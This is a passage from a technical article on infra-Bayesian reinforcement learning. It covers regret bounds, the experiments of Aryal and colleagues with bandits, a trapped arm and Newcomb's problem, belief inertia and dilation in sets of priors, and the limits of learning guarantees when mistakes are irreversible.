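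To decide, the algorithm looks for actions that either earn enough or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well this can work. It is roughly the largest shortfall from the assured value among hypotheses that the agent's actions cannot distinguish from the current estimate to within a margin ε. When good estimation is possible, the regret bound grows like √T if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and like T^(3/4) if it shrinks like √ε. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below a multiple of T^q for any q < 1.

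In Kosoy's linear setting, this approach reduces the factor D² to D. Appel and Kosoy also consider tasks with several steps per episode, such as those of a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but describing the people requires sets of probabilities. For problems with finitely many states, their bound grows like √T over T episodes, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T in this setting.

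### Value above the floor

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems where the situation does not change between rounds. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In another test, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent two arms. The first pays one unit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew each round. The agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than someone who knows them, and this gap never closes. An agent that always played the first arm could lose an average of 0.5 per round. The Bayesian agents in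 this test had priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed range, and some of those priors lead to playing the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the range would lead to playing the second.

Their agent would not switch even if the first arm kept giving higher rewards. They defend this as correct because an adversary could make that arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. But the blue coin was rigged in the same way, and this did no lasting harm to an agent that followed the best average. Here such an agent would also earn at least 0.4 per round in the long run, and it would find the first arm if that arm stayed better.

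Strict maximin rules this policy out, because each trial of the first arm loses 0.1 in the worst case. The guarantee requires only that regret per round tend to zero, so it allows some such trials. The failure to learn from the first arm's record therefore comes from the decision rule, not the guarantee.

### A bandit with a trap

A further experiment makes it easier to measure how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of one unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a definite prior probability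 to the world being risky.

The table shows results for agents that always choose the action they currently consider best. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
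| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 9.6 units of expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median run in the mostly risky setting contains one pull of the trapped arm. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to playing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, whereas the well-calibrated Bayesian typically plays it once.

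The Bayesian agent that does so badly in risky worlds has a correctly specified prior. It gives risk a probability of 0.01 and each arrangement of the arms a probability of 1/2, so the true world has a prior weight of 0.005. Dominance and absolute continuity both hold, and the agent's total expected divergence from the truth is at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats. This bound does little to protect the agent, because pulls without a catastrophe reveal almost nothing about the trap, and the observation that does reveal it comes with a loss of 1,000 units. The experiment therefore tests a badly weighted prior and does not show what happens when the prior omits the truth.

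The Bayesian also fails only if it gives the risky world a very low weight. In that world, each pull of the better-paying arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which lowers the arm's value by 10 units per pull. If the Bayesian assigns the risky world probability α, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other, so the Bayesian avoids it whenever α is above 0.04. A designer who is unsure about the risk could therefore get the same protection from a prior of 0.05 as from Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian could also become less cautious if someone else pulled the arm many times without a catastrophe.

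A test of misspecification would need a world outside both agents' hypotheses, such as one where the lower-reward arm has the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent would have no guarantee there, and its caution would at first lead it to prefer the trapped arm.

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian. With the prior of 0.01 in mostly risky worlds, the median regret was still 595.2.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 units in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it already knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so the experiment tested how it evaluates policies and involved no learning.

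They also note that their agent handles only finite sets of outcomes and small hypothesis spaces, and they leave problems with many steps to future work. Its regret bounds also remain linear, so the shortfall per round need not shrink. This is consistent with the √T bounds of Appel and Kosoy, which use a different benchmark. For example, an agent that always plays the second of the two arms above has linear regret against someone who knows the probabilities, but none against the assured value of 0.4.

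### How closely a set must fit

A set-valued prior can protect an agent in an environment that none of its hypotheses describes completely. Suppose the agent loses 10 dollars whenever the next bit is 1, whatever it does, and can also choose a pointless action that costs another dollar. A bit is 1 if its position is not divisible by any square greater than 1, as with positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and 0 otherwise. About 60.8 per cent of the bits are 1.

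An ordinary learner whose hypotheses are simple random machines assigns this sequence an extremely low probability. It could therefore choose the pointless action for as long as the bits follow this sequence and still have low expected regret under each of its hypotheses.

Suppose a learner has the hypothesis that bits at multiples of 4 or 9 are 0 and that the others are unconstrained. In the worst case, two thirds of the bits are 1, so the hypothesis guarantees an average loss of at most 6.67 dollars per bit. An agent with the blind spot would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 dollars per bit on the actual sequence, which exceeds 6.67, so no agent that has learned this hypothesis can have the blind spot.

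The argument excludes a given mistake only if some set containing the truth has a worst case that is worse than the actual environment by less than the mistake costs. If the pointless action cost only 50 cents, the blind spot would lead to a loss of 6.58 dollars per bit, which is within the limit. Adding the constraint that multiples of 25 are also 0 would bring the worst case closer to the actual environment, but someone has to think of each such constraint or find a class of hypotheses that includes it.

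The gap between the assured and the actual value also allows foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent knows that it gains a dollar in every round in which it keeps its hand off a hot stove. It also gains money from the weather, in amounts that it cannot predict and that are zero in the worst case. The assured value is one dollar per round. If the agent touches the stove once for every dollar that the weather has brought, its total never falls below the assured value. The guarantee therefore permits this policy, even though the agent knows that each touch forfeits a dollar.

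Natural algorithms plausibly would not do this, though that depends on the particular algorithm and does not follow from the regret bound. An algorithm like Kosoy's follows the best policy of some hypothesis that fits the data, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis made touching it worthwhile. But it seems that a learner with a sufficiently rich class of hypotheses will always have some hypothesis on which touching the stove brings a later benefit, so occasional tests may be unavoidable.

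Another reply is to add hypotheses about the weather, such as that it brings at least 5 dollars a round on average. The assured value would then rise to 6 dollars, and the agent could no longer waste its gains. But a bound on an average has to specify the period it covers. An environment whose good and bad spells keep getting longer, like the doubling blocks, violates every requirement of the form "at least 35 good rounds in every 100". If the period instead grows with the agent's lifetime, the class may stop being learnable. For example, to test the hypothesis that a stove burns for the first half of the agent's life and makes gold afterwards, the agent would have to keep getting burned for half its life.

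It is doubtful whether anyone can specify a class of sets that is small enough for an agent to use and fits the real world closely enough to exclude serious mistakes. The square example does show that an incomplete description can be enough, which the ordinary regret bounds do not show. But a rich Bayesian prior can sometimes do equally well. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of Solomonoff's prior learns that all even-numbered bits are 0, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. It appears to be an open question whether this prior also learns the right probability when each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 0.8.

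### Sets that never narrow

Making the sets wider makes it easier to include the truth, but it can also prevent learning. Consider a coin of unknown bias and a prior that acts as though the learner had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in N tosses, it forecasts heads with probability

(h + a)/(N + a + b).

Laplace's rule has a = b = 1, and the sceptic from the first section has a = 1 and b = 8. A learner who wants to assume nothing might use the set of all such priors with positive a and b. Before the first toss, the forecasts cover the whole range between 0 and 1. They still do after a million heads in a row, because b can be as large as we like. For example, the prior with a = 1 and b = 100 million then gives heads a probability of less than 0.01. This failure of a set to narrow is called belief inertia.

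Stewart and Nielsen extended merging to sets of priors in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2019). The priors must still be absolutely continuous with respect to one another. For the set of all mixtures of finitely many such priors, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives a short proof of merging. If the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to these priors, each of them merges with it. After any observations, a mixture's opinion is a weighted average of its components' opinions, so it is no further from the truth than the worst of them. The whole set therefore shrinks towards the true probabilities.

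The coin priors meet the compatibility condition, since they all spread their credence over the same biases. Any two merge with probability 1 under either prior. But there are infinitely many priors, and some pairs take arbitrarily long to merge, so they are never all close at once. Fixing the total a + b restores learning. If the total is 2, the forecasts after 7 heads in 10 tosses lie between 7/12 and 9/12, and after N tosses the range is 2/(N+2) wide.

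Compatibility also fails for the simplest credal set of coins, which contains the coin with bias 0.4, the coin with bias 0.6 and their mixtures. The two coins are mutually singular, so updating each member separately never makes all the members agree. The infra-Bayesian guarantee doesn't need compatibility because it concerns rewards, not agreement within a set. An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn by shifting weight between sets. A designer who wants it to learn a coin's bias can make each bias a separate hypothesis, as a Bayesian would, and use sets only for what the agent cannot learn.

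An observation can even widen the range of probabilities whatever its result, which is known as dilation. In the previous section's ticket example, seeing the first toss widened the probability of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Updating each prior separately would cost a maximin learner 20 cents there, so the learner would pay up to that amount beforehand not to see the toss. The infra-Bayesian update rule avoids this loss, but the first toss still gives the learner no useful information about the second.

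### Irreversible mistakes

Using sets as hypotheses does not solve the earlier problem of the two levers, only one of which ever yields a prize. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with one member, so the class containing both possibilities is still unlearnable. Any policy that pulls one lever has the largest possible regret under the hypothesis that the other yields the prize.

The designer could put both possibilities into one set. If the adversary can foresee which lever the agent will pull, the assured value is then zero. The class becomes learnable only because every policy meets that guarantee, including one that loses all the prizes.

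The positive results therefore restrict the environments they cover. Appel and Kosoy's multi-step tasks are divided into episodes that each start afresh. There is a learning theorem for a single unbroken run with finitely many states, but it requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The trap experiment is also restricted, since the agent loses 1,000 units in a catastrophe but the later rounds are unchanged. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead avoids irreversible harm by leaving risky decisions to its mentor.
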